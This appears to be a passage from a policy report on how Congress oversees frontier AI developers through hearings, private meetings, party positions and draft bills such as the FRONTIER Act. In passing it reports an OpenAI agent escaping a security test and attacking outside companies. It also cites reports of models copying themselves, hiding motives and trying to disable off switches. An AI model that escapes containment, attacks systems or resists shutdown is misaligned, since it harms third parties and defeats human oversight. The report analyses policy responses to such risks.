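The executives appear to have replaced a public appearance with private meetings. Briefly's *Scoop*, an excerpt from a March 2026 Axios report, describes how companies arranged for lower-level executives to testify and for their leaders to attend largely closed roundtables afterwards. A committee spokesperson said that the private format would "allow for more substantive discussions". The committee's meeting with Anthropic that month centred on export controls and distillation, a way of copying a powerful model's abilities into a smaller one. Several people familiar with the meeting called its tone "friendly".

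### Briefings on models that can hack

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the committee's staff on new models with advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) described the briefing as one of the first of its kind for lawmakers. Anthropic had held back its Mythos Preview model from public release because the model could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws.

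Graham and a colleague from Anthropic's policy team gave members a closed briefing on 13 May, with a live demonstration of Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos*. An attendee said that members of both parties focused on preserving the American advantage in computing power. They also asked whether federal agencies were using Mythos, and how the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic affected that use. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company resisted pressure to allow uses of Claude that it opposed.

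A committee aide said the demonstration had "reinforced the urgency" of giving federal agencies access to the most advanced American models, so the agencies could fix flaws before enemies found them. That conclusion is sensible, but it also suited Anthropic, which wanted to keep its government customers. A developer's own demonstration gives members little basis for judging how often the model fails or how well its safeguards work.

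Some of the members most responsible for the subject were absent. Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the committee's senior Democrat, could not attend, and neither could Ogles and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the Republican and Democratic leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee. Ramirez's office said staff would brief her on the meeting. Ogles planned a hearing on Mythos, and committee Democrats asked for a classified briefing.

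### Altman's meetings in June and July 2026

Altman was next due to meet congressional leaders on 3 June 2026, including Speaker Mike Johnson, Chuck Schumer and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, Semafor reported. He was also due to see Bernie Sanders about the senator's plan for public ownership of AI companies.

OpenAI was preparing its own policy framework at the time. It also wanted several important states to pass matching laws that would together work as a national standard if Congress did nothing. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global public affairs, called this "reverse federalism" in Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026).

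Lehane also announced that Altman would return in late July to brief officials and lawmakers on a new family of models and its effects on work. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was meeting policymakers the week of the announcement. He was lobbying for an independent regulator that would vet models with input from the industry, a plan much like one the administration was considering.

Before Altman met senators on 29 July, an experimental OpenAI agent had escaped a controlled security test and attacked two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The senators included Moreno and Jon Husted, both Ohio Republicans, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, according to The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026). He was also due to meet Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee.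 Altman, who had come to talk about the next model, said they had discussed the hack "a little bit" but that it was not the focus.

Altman told reporters that he had not discussed specific bills, but was "certainly" supportive of legislation on AI and cybersecurity. He thought it was important for the government to be able to test models with new levels of capability, but did not commit to supporting mandatory vetting, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). He was more open to government testing than he had been in May 2025, but was asking for much less regulation than in 2023, when he proposed licences.

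He declined to tell the reporters what the new model could do. Anything the senators learned about the model came from the company selling it, and outside researchers could not check that information.

### The White House meeting of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all called for more government oversight of AI. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said he spoke that night with Amy Klobuchar about legislation they were working on, according to the Associated Press.

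The companies agreed much less on what the legislation should contain. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic was sceptical, as were Democrats and AI safety groups, who said the talks risked letting the industry police itself.

On 29 September Trump and Johnson had lunch at the White House with a group that included Amodei, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Musk also joined the meeting. Johnson was the only member of Congress Roll Call named among the guests. He told reporters afterwards that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel", but did not promise a bill. He praised an industry statement of principles that described internal controls and outside reviews.

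Later that day the White House released a *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, which Trump and the executives had signed. It made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and left open the possibility of putting the promised steps into law "over time". The agreement gave the companies the president's endorsement without requiring them to accept a regulator, and it gave Johnson a reason to hold off on legislation.

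Warner asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill that would create an AI safety board with enforceable standards. Cruz objected, saying the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power and that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". Schatz, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock market listings in history would regulate themselves. Sixteen months earlier, he had assured Cruz that Democrats on the committee did not want preapproval, but he now backed a bill that would give the government access to new models at least 45 days before release.

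### Jensen Huang under oath

Huang had a much harder time in December 2026. Nvidia supplies the chips that developers use to train models, and Congress was investigating how some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China despite export controls. House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Two days later he testified publicly under oath to the Senate Banking Committee.

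Senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that US officials were investigating for smuggling. They also asked about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that". She also thanked the Republican chair, Tim Scott of South Carolina, for holding the hearing in public (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

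Huang had long denied that smugglers were getting Nvidia's most advanced chips into China, but he told senators that he now believed they were, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

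The committee also used, or threatened to use, its formal powers. Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve all relevant documents. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

About three hours of public questioning led Nvidia to change its account in an important way, which a friendly private briefing probably would not have done. But the senators had advantages they lack with frontier AI developers. Export controls were already law, there was evidence that someone had broken them, and both parties wanted to keep the chips from China. A senator who questions Altman about an escaped agent has no federal safety standard by which to judge OpenAI's conduct.

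### Where the companies disagree

| Company | What its leaders have sought or supported | Position on outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Faster construction of data centres and power supply; a national standard, through matching state laws if necessary | Favours government ability to test models; no commitment to mandatory vetting in July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Chip export controls, transparency rules and a policy on job displacement | Wants basic tests with public results; sceptical of the Senate Commerce talks |
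| Google | Hassabis's plan for an independent regulator | The regulator would vet models, with industry input |
| Meta | Zuckerberg attended the September 2026 White House meeting | Voluntary joint commitment |
| xAI | Musk called for more oversight in September 2026 and attended the White House meeting | Voluntary joint commitment |

The most direct conflict over trade is between Anthropic and Nvidia. Huang told the Senate that American companies should be able to sell older chips abroad where the government allows it. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called that position "totally unacceptable". Nvidia would gain from those sales, while Anthropic would gain if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. However, Amodei said that Anthropic's own ban on supplying Chinese-owned companies affected hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

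OpenAI and Anthropic disagree over the Senate talks, but they are closer on state law. Both supported a Massachusetts proposal that would require the largest developers to do more to identify catastrophic risks. In Congress, they differ mainly over how far a federal law should rely on companies to check themselves.

Hassabis's plan goes further than Altman was willing to go in July, but its effect would depend on how much the industry influenced the regulator. It is harder to tell what Meta and xAI would accept. Signing a voluntary commitment at the White House requires little of a company, and Musk's general call for oversight did not specify which powers a regulator should have.

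### Who gets access

Only three of the contacts in the first table included a public hearing, and Altman, in May 2025, was the only head of a frontier AI developer to appear at one. The companies met privately with members of both parties but favoured those who could help or hinder them. Altman met party leaders, and Anthropic met repeatedly with a committee responsible for cybersecurity. Two of the senators Altman met in July represent Ohio, where OpenAI and Nvidia reportedly planned to use a 10-gigawatt data centre. The participants did not say whether they had discussed the data centre.

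The witness lists were narrower than in 2023, when academics testified beside both Altman and Amodei and union representatives attended Schumer's workforce forum. None of the eight witnesses at the hearings of May and December 2025 came from a union or a university. Seven worked for technology companies, and the eighth was the founding partner of a venture firm.

Unions and researchers also meet privately with lawmakers and have other ways to reach them. In September 2026, outside experts briefed senators at Sanders's invitation. Congress publishes no general log of private meetings, so nobody can fully compare these groups' access with that of company leaders.

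Even if unions and university researchers had equal time with lawmakers, the companies would have an advantage. They can show members an unreleased model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, while a union or a university researcher usually has to wait for its release. A lawmaker who wants to know what is coming needs the companies' cooperation, and so has a reason to keep the relationship friendly. The public can watch the hearings, but depends on what participants choose to tell reporters about the private meetings.

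## How do lawmakers of each party see catastrophic risk from AI?

Democrats generally want stricter rules for AI than Republicans do, but *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) described lawmakers as "all over the map" even within their own parties. In September 2026, one Republican senator asked the Senate to require an off switch for advanced AI, and another blocked him. A third was investigating OpenAI because its agents had broken into another company. The Republican president called the danger from AI a hoax.

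Of seven prominent proposals on catastrophic risk that members had introduced or were drafting that month, four had backers from both parties. One came from a Republican alone, one from Democrats, and one from Bernie Sanders and a House Democrat. Sponsors are a small and unusually interested group, so the count is weak evidence of how other members would vote.

Some members doubt that a catastrophe is likely. Those who take the risk seriously disagree about who should be able to stop a company.

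| Position | Best-known holders | Who should judge whether a model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Put innovation and the race with China first | Mike Johnson, Ted Cruz | Mainly the companies; Cruz wants a role for "independent judges" |
| Distrust the companies | Josh Hawley | Federal testers |
| Want binding safety rules | Richard Blumenthal, Ted Lieu, Maria Cantwell, Mark Warner | Federal agencies with mandatory standards or emergency powers |
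| Seek a deal with Republicans | Amy Klobuchar, Lori Trahan | Developers, answering to the Commerce Department |
| Want to stop and then regulate | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | A federal regulator, before advanced development resumes |

### Republicans who put the race with China first

Speaker Johnson thinks the industry's warnings about human extinction are overstated. He said on 15 September that the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He said they should slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would make the country lose "our edge to China".

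The argument about competition with China is strongest against a moratorium. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, the United States could lose its lead without removing the danger. But only one of the seven proposals, from Sanders and Casar, would halt development. The others rely on measures such as testing, safety plans or an off switch, which would take time and money but let companies continue. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, told the Associated Press that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without "harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race".

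Competition is a further problem for Johnson's faith in self-regulation. A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to overtake it, so each may keep going even if all would prefer a slower pace. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September, he said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Asked later that month why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

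Cruz takes the risk more seriously than Johnson does. He said he shared the concerns about AI safety, and he was working on a catastrophic-risk bill with Thune and Klobuchar. But his main worry is government power. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges" rather than the safety board in Warner's bill. Those judges would still need access to the models and a standard to apply, and Warner's board was meant to supply both.

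Other Republicans are harder to classify. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who is retiring, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but wanted the industry to take the first step on regulation. He proposed that companies start "a Manhattan Project" to work out their own rules and penalties, some of which Congress could later write into law. Rick Scott of Florida doubted that Congress could regulate AI at all, citing its failures on election security and the budget.

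### Hawley's distrust of the companies

In 2023 Hawley told Amodei that control of AI by a handful of companies was a serious problem in itself. He still distrusts those companies, and his bill with Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control. The two senators wrote to congressional leaders in September that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

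Hawley presented the bill to fellow Republicans as a modest step. He said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and he wanted to "put a little more process around it". Two weeks later he went further in *The Washington Post*, arguing that companies should have to put their models through national security tests before release. Roll Call, referring to Hawley, wrote that "at least one Republican" favoured mandatory testing.

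His approach could strengthen the companies he distrusts, because OpenAI and Google can afford a long federal evaluation more easily than a new competitor. Blumenthal raised this risk of regulatory capture in 2023. Exempting smaller developers would reduce it. Federal testers would also need to know what to measure, and they would depend on the developers for access and much of the expertise.

### Democrats who want binding rules

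Blumenthal has wanted mandatory testing since 2023, but some of his colleagues took up the issue later. Lieu co-chaired the House task force whose December 2024 report had no chapter on catastrophic risk. By July 2026 he was sponsoring a bill that would let the government order a dangerous model shut down. Brian Schatz has also moved towards mandatory rules since 2025.

These Democrats argue that commercial pressure makes voluntary promises unreliable. Cantwell told the Senate on 15 September that the country needed "strong federal standards" and "independent testing". Warner thinks Congress should legislate on catastrophic risk before other AI issues. He said that if Congress does not "get safety right", it may also miss its chance to deal with jobs, legal liability and national security.

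Lieu makes a more practical argument, that the government should set its procedures before an emergency. He bases it on an episode in June 2026, when the Commerce Department decided that the safeguards on Anthropic's two most powerful models were too weak and used export controls against them. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* explains that the order barred only foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until 1 July. Lieu called export control "a blunt trade instrument" that offers no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

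Trump takes the opposite view, writing in September that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The June episode partly supports him, since officials did get the models taken offline, but it also supports Lieu's point that the power they used was poorly suited to the task.

Any agency that can block a model answers to the president. An administration that considers the danger a hoax might never use the power to block models, and another might use it against a company it dislikes. Fixed thresholds and court review would limit such abuse, but neither can make a reluctant president act. Democrats also disagree about which agency to trust. Lieu's bill relies on the Department of Homeland Security, while Trahan wants the work done in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it".

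### Democrats looking for a deal

Klobuchar has focused more on harms that people already experience, such as the voice-cloning scams she raised in 2023. By September 2026 she was negotiating with Thune and Cruz over a bill on catastrophic risk. Critics, including Anthropic, feared the talks would let the industry police itself.

The reported terms were tougher than that criticism implies. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the negotiators were considering a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they also wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models, and that they would override state AI laws. The duty's effect would depend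 heavily on what counted as "reasonable". If the secretary accepted whatever most companies were already doing, the duty would change little, and the states would still lose their own rules.

In the House, Trahan accepted a three-year override of state laws to agree on a draft bill with Jay Obernolte. The override made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and some Democrats, although Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited her work as an example of what his party was doing on AI. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was founding an Innovators Caucus with Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican. The group is meant to bring small AI businesses into policymaking and to start work on a federal framework.

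These members have good reason to compromise, because most bills need Republican votes in the Senate. But Warner's warning about priorities applies most directly to them. A weak law could reduce the pressure on Congress to pass a stronger one.

### Sanders's proposed ban

Sen. Bernie Sanders goes furthest. On 3 September, he and Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than people. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders said AI companies' leaders acknowledge that they do not fully understand the technology, so it is "irresponsible for society to allow them to move forward", as ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026)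 reported.

Johnson's point about China is a serious objection to this plan. The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the American pause would take effect whether or not other countries signed. Regulators would also need a way to tell that a system was approaching superintelligence before anyone had built one. They could set the threshold so low that it banned useful products, or so high that the ban came too late.

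Some on the right share Sanders's alarm, at least outside Congress. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, spoke at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington on 15 September, as did Sanders and Trahan.

### Two proposals for an off switch

John Kennedy and Lieu both want developers to be able to shut down their most advanced models, but they disagree about who should decide to do it.

Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision with the company. Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, and that a model could end up beyond human control. He told Everett and Gold that he chose a narrow bill because he thought anything larger "would be impossible" before the election and probably afterwards too.

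Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a conservative Texas Republican. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, limit or shut down a model after a serious incident. Such incidents would include a loss of control, or unintended behaviour that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Developers could be fined up to $2 million a day for not having a working switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

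The two sponsors of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The incident gave them an occasion to introduce the bill, but the draft text is dated 13 July, before the disclosure.

The emergency power might not have applied to that attack. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which covers deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. OpenAI's agents were taking a security test when they broke out. The exclusion probably makes sense for a test that stays contained, since developers should not face penalties for looking for dangerous behaviour, but it makes much less sense once a model has attacked someone outside the test.

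Rep. Ted Lieu says in an account published by his office that the AI kill switch bill would not affect open-weight models. Anyone can download and run those, so the original developer cannot recall them. Closed models might also resist being shut down. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* noted that developers had already caught models copying themselves, hiding their motives and trying to disable an off switch. A legal duty to maintain a switch would therefore be more useful if someone regularly tested the switch. The bill does include testing before release and incident reports, according to 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a campaign page with text supplied by ControlAI, a group backing the bill.

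### Warnings from inside the companies

On 28 July more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the United States to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to slow development, a more limited request than Sanders's call for an immediate pause. The letter later had more than 1,300 signatures, according to 5 Calls.

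Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September and suggested that a pause could be a solution. That week, three Anthropic researchers said publicly that there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within the next decade. Their estimate is a personal judgement that nobody can test as they would a weather forecast, but it got senators' attention because it came from people building the technology, who had little obvious reason to frighten their employer's customers.

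Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, quoted the three researchers in a letter to Altman dated 9 September. He used the letter to open an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026). He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not taken more drastic action once its researchers knew the agents were out of control, and complained that the company had "redacted many important details" from its own report. A team from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research had also investigated, but its work was incomplete and limited in scope.

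Hawley asked 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, and requested a wide range of documents. As chair of that subcommittee he cannot issue a subpoena alone, so OpenAI could choose how much to give him. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models. A company spokesperson answered both senators by pointing to OpenAI's published investigation, which Hawley had already criticized for its gaps.

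### The call for oversight and Trump's reply

A Senate bill on AI safety looked close for a few days. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce one the following week. On 12 September, Altman, Amodei and Musk called for more government oversight, and Thune spoke to Klobuchar that night about a "path forward".

Johnson responded the next day, telling CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation" and describing its role as a "partnership" with the companies, according to Gold and Wu.

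Trump was much harsher on 14 September, when he wrote on Truth Social that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He also wrote that China would do nothing to hinder AI, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Trump's question about motives is fair. Established companies sometimes seek regulation because it burdens newcomers more, and executives may exaggerate a danger to make their products seem powerful. Such motives would be a reason to examine the companies' proposals closely, but they would not disprove the risk. They also would not explain why employees were resigning, and the attack on Hugging Face had already happened.

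### Two days in the Capitol

On 15 September House Democrats met in private to discuss AI. They had several bills to choose from, and Lieu had been urging the party's leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the House. By the end of the day neither party had united behind a plan, Roll Call reported. Several Republican senators said they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, did not expect a proposal to reach a vote.

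Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to the leaders of Congress asking for a vote on their testing bill. Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before it left for a six-week recess until after the election. With the House away, no bill could become law before November, even if the Senate passed one.

Sanders had arranged an hour-long private briefing for senators of both parties the next afternoon. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, often called the "Godfather of AI"; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. In his letter inviting colleagues, Sanders wrote that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions" about AI (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). No company was due to speak (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes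 a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

The line-up gave senators an alternative to the companies' own demonstrations, and Cotra could tell them about an actual incident. But the line-up was also one-sided, because senators would not have heard from an expert who doubted the risk. Hinton and Tegmark had both long called for more caution, and Sanders had already announced his bill.

That evening Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to pass his shutdown bill, and Rand Paul objected. Paul said the open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy had described a rule for anyone selling an "advanced AI model", so a careful definition of that term could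 probably have dealt with much of Paul's concern, but the request for unanimous consent left no time to negotiate one.

Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy rejected the idea because he thought another study would cause more delay. The next day Paul said that regulating a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor would be "crazy", according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Congress had by then spent three years on hearings, forums and two long reports, so his request for more study is less persuasive. His case against passing this text without a markup was stronger.

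A poll that made headlines that week found that a majority of Americans also saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity. The finding suggests that Johnson and Trump were more dismissive than much of the public, though people can see such a risk without supporting any particular law or letting it decide their vote.

### How the Senate talks stalled

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled by 29 September. Both senators said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement, so any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress. He said he was "frustrated by that".

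Cruz blocked Warner's safety board bill the same day. Warner told the Senate that he had not spoken to a single member of either party who thought Congress should do nothing. Two weeks earlier, Kennedy had said there was "no appetite in my caucus" for doing anything. Both may have reported their conversations accurately, since senators can agree in private that Congress should act and still refuse to support a specific bill. Kennedy's account is the better guide to the chances of Republican votes, because he attends the party's private meetings and had just tried to win its support.

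Members' actions that month matched their stated positions fairly closely. Johnson deferred to the companies and Trump, Hawley targeted OpenAI, and Democrats pressed for mandatory standards. The Republicans who wanted new rules did not control the House schedule, and in the Senate a single objection blocked each attempt at a quick vote.

Warner had predicted that Congress would wait for a disaster, telling the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Schatz said the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a catastrophe before the election, and otherwise take up the issue in the lame-duck session. In October Cantwell, who had not taken part in Cruz's negotiations, released her own framework on catastrophic risk. The same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems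 Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

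## What would the main oversight bills require of AI developers?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had drafted four main bills to oversee frontier AI developers. Each would subject the most powerful models to some outside check, but the bills differ over what happens when a model is found to be dangerous. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, a developer that cooperated with the testers could still release the model. The FRONTIER Act would allow the release unless the government ordered a stop. The MONITOR Act would require federal approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would require the model to meet federal safety standards.

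| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | One Republican, one Democrat | One Republican, one Democrat | One Democrat | One Democrat | Two Democrats, one Republican |
| Who checks | Energy Department | Private auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
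| Must a model pass before release? | No | No | No binding federal standard | Yes, it needs approval | Yes, it must meet government standards |
| What the government could stop | Release by a developer that refuses to take part | Training, release or internal use that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Dangerous models | Release, by withholding approval | Release of unacceptably dangerous models; emergency halts |

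The talks between Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz stalled in September. Terms had been reported, but no bill had been published, so the table leaves out those terms.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. It covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whatever the developer's size. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to pass a law approving it. The bill's duties apply to anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use, and they begin when a developer takes steps to start a training run.

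Developers would have to take part in a new Energy Department testing programme. On request, they would hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone with the weights can run the model, so the department would hold some of the most valuable files in the industry. Its testers would attack each model in classified conditions, using methods at least as good as those they expect from real attackers.

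The testers would look for signs that a model might escape control, deceive its operators, threaten critical infrastructure or be used as a weapon by a foreign adversary. Some definitions are very broad. "Loss of control" includes any behaviour that goes against an operator's instructions, which happens fairly often with ordinary chatbots. The list of dangers also includes a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets", which a laboratory test of a single model could hardly measure.

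The bill would ban release only by developers that refuse to take part in testing or withhold what the department asks for. These developers would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. A developer that cooperates would receive a report on its model's risks, but the bill sets no standard that the model must meet and would not require the developer to fix those risks. The text does not make clear whether the developer must wait for the results before releasing the model.

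In 2023 the same two senators wanted an independent body to license developers. Their bill would instead give the energy secretary 360 days from enactment to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. The programme would also prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, welcomed that option in its supportive analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, as evidence that the sponsors take superintelligence seriously.

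The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill is best understood as a way to gather evidence for a stronger law.

### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They introduced it on 23 July 2026, making one part of Obernolte and Trahan's broader June draft a separate bill. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a California Democrat and one of the six sponsors, said researchers, experts and civil society advocates had helped improve that draft.

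The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
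| Large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

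A developer has to exceed both the revenue and the spending figure to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion of investors' money but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however dangerous its model was. A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That limit would become a problem if better training methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

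The annual auditor would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, the document that describes how it measures and controls catastrophic risk. A company with a weak framework could pass by following it. The licensed verifier would instead judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough.

Under the bill, a model is good enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore justify a larger risk by predicting larger benefits, and nobody can estimate either with much precision. The verifier would propose its own methods for weighing benefits against risk, and the under secretary would have to approve them before granting a licence.

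Verifiers would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. They would send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften a finding before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether that response was adequate. The text sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation, although the under secretary could make some corrections compulsory by rule.

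Most of the reporting and audit rules would carry fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The US attorney general could sue to collect the fines, and so could state attorneys general who had opted in to receive the reports.

Large developers would have a year from enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and the largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable licence. If the government took the full 180 days and then issued a licence immediately, that deadline would fall about 18 months after enactment.

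### How a FRONTIER Act emergency order would work

The July bill would also let the commerce secretary restrict or suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would apply from enactment to all frontier developers, including those in the lowest tier, and would cover training and internal use as well as release.

Before issuing a provisional order, the secretary would normally notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip both steps if the danger was too immediate. After receiving the order, the developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from that request to decide. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, so if both sides used all their time, the secretary would have five days left to issue a final order.

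A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it repeatedly with a new finding each time. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Until a final order was issued, it could challenge a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. Violating either kind of order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

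The power may be wider than its name suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. A secretary could argue that a model that can help a terrorist poses a present risk, even if no one is preparing an attack. A court might well read the words more narrowly.

The bill would also limit the government by making emergency orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, if the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026 for that reason, it would have had to use an emergency order instead of export controls. Anthropic would have had a hearing and a time limit, and officials could have restricted particular users or uses.

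### The stronger bills of late 2026

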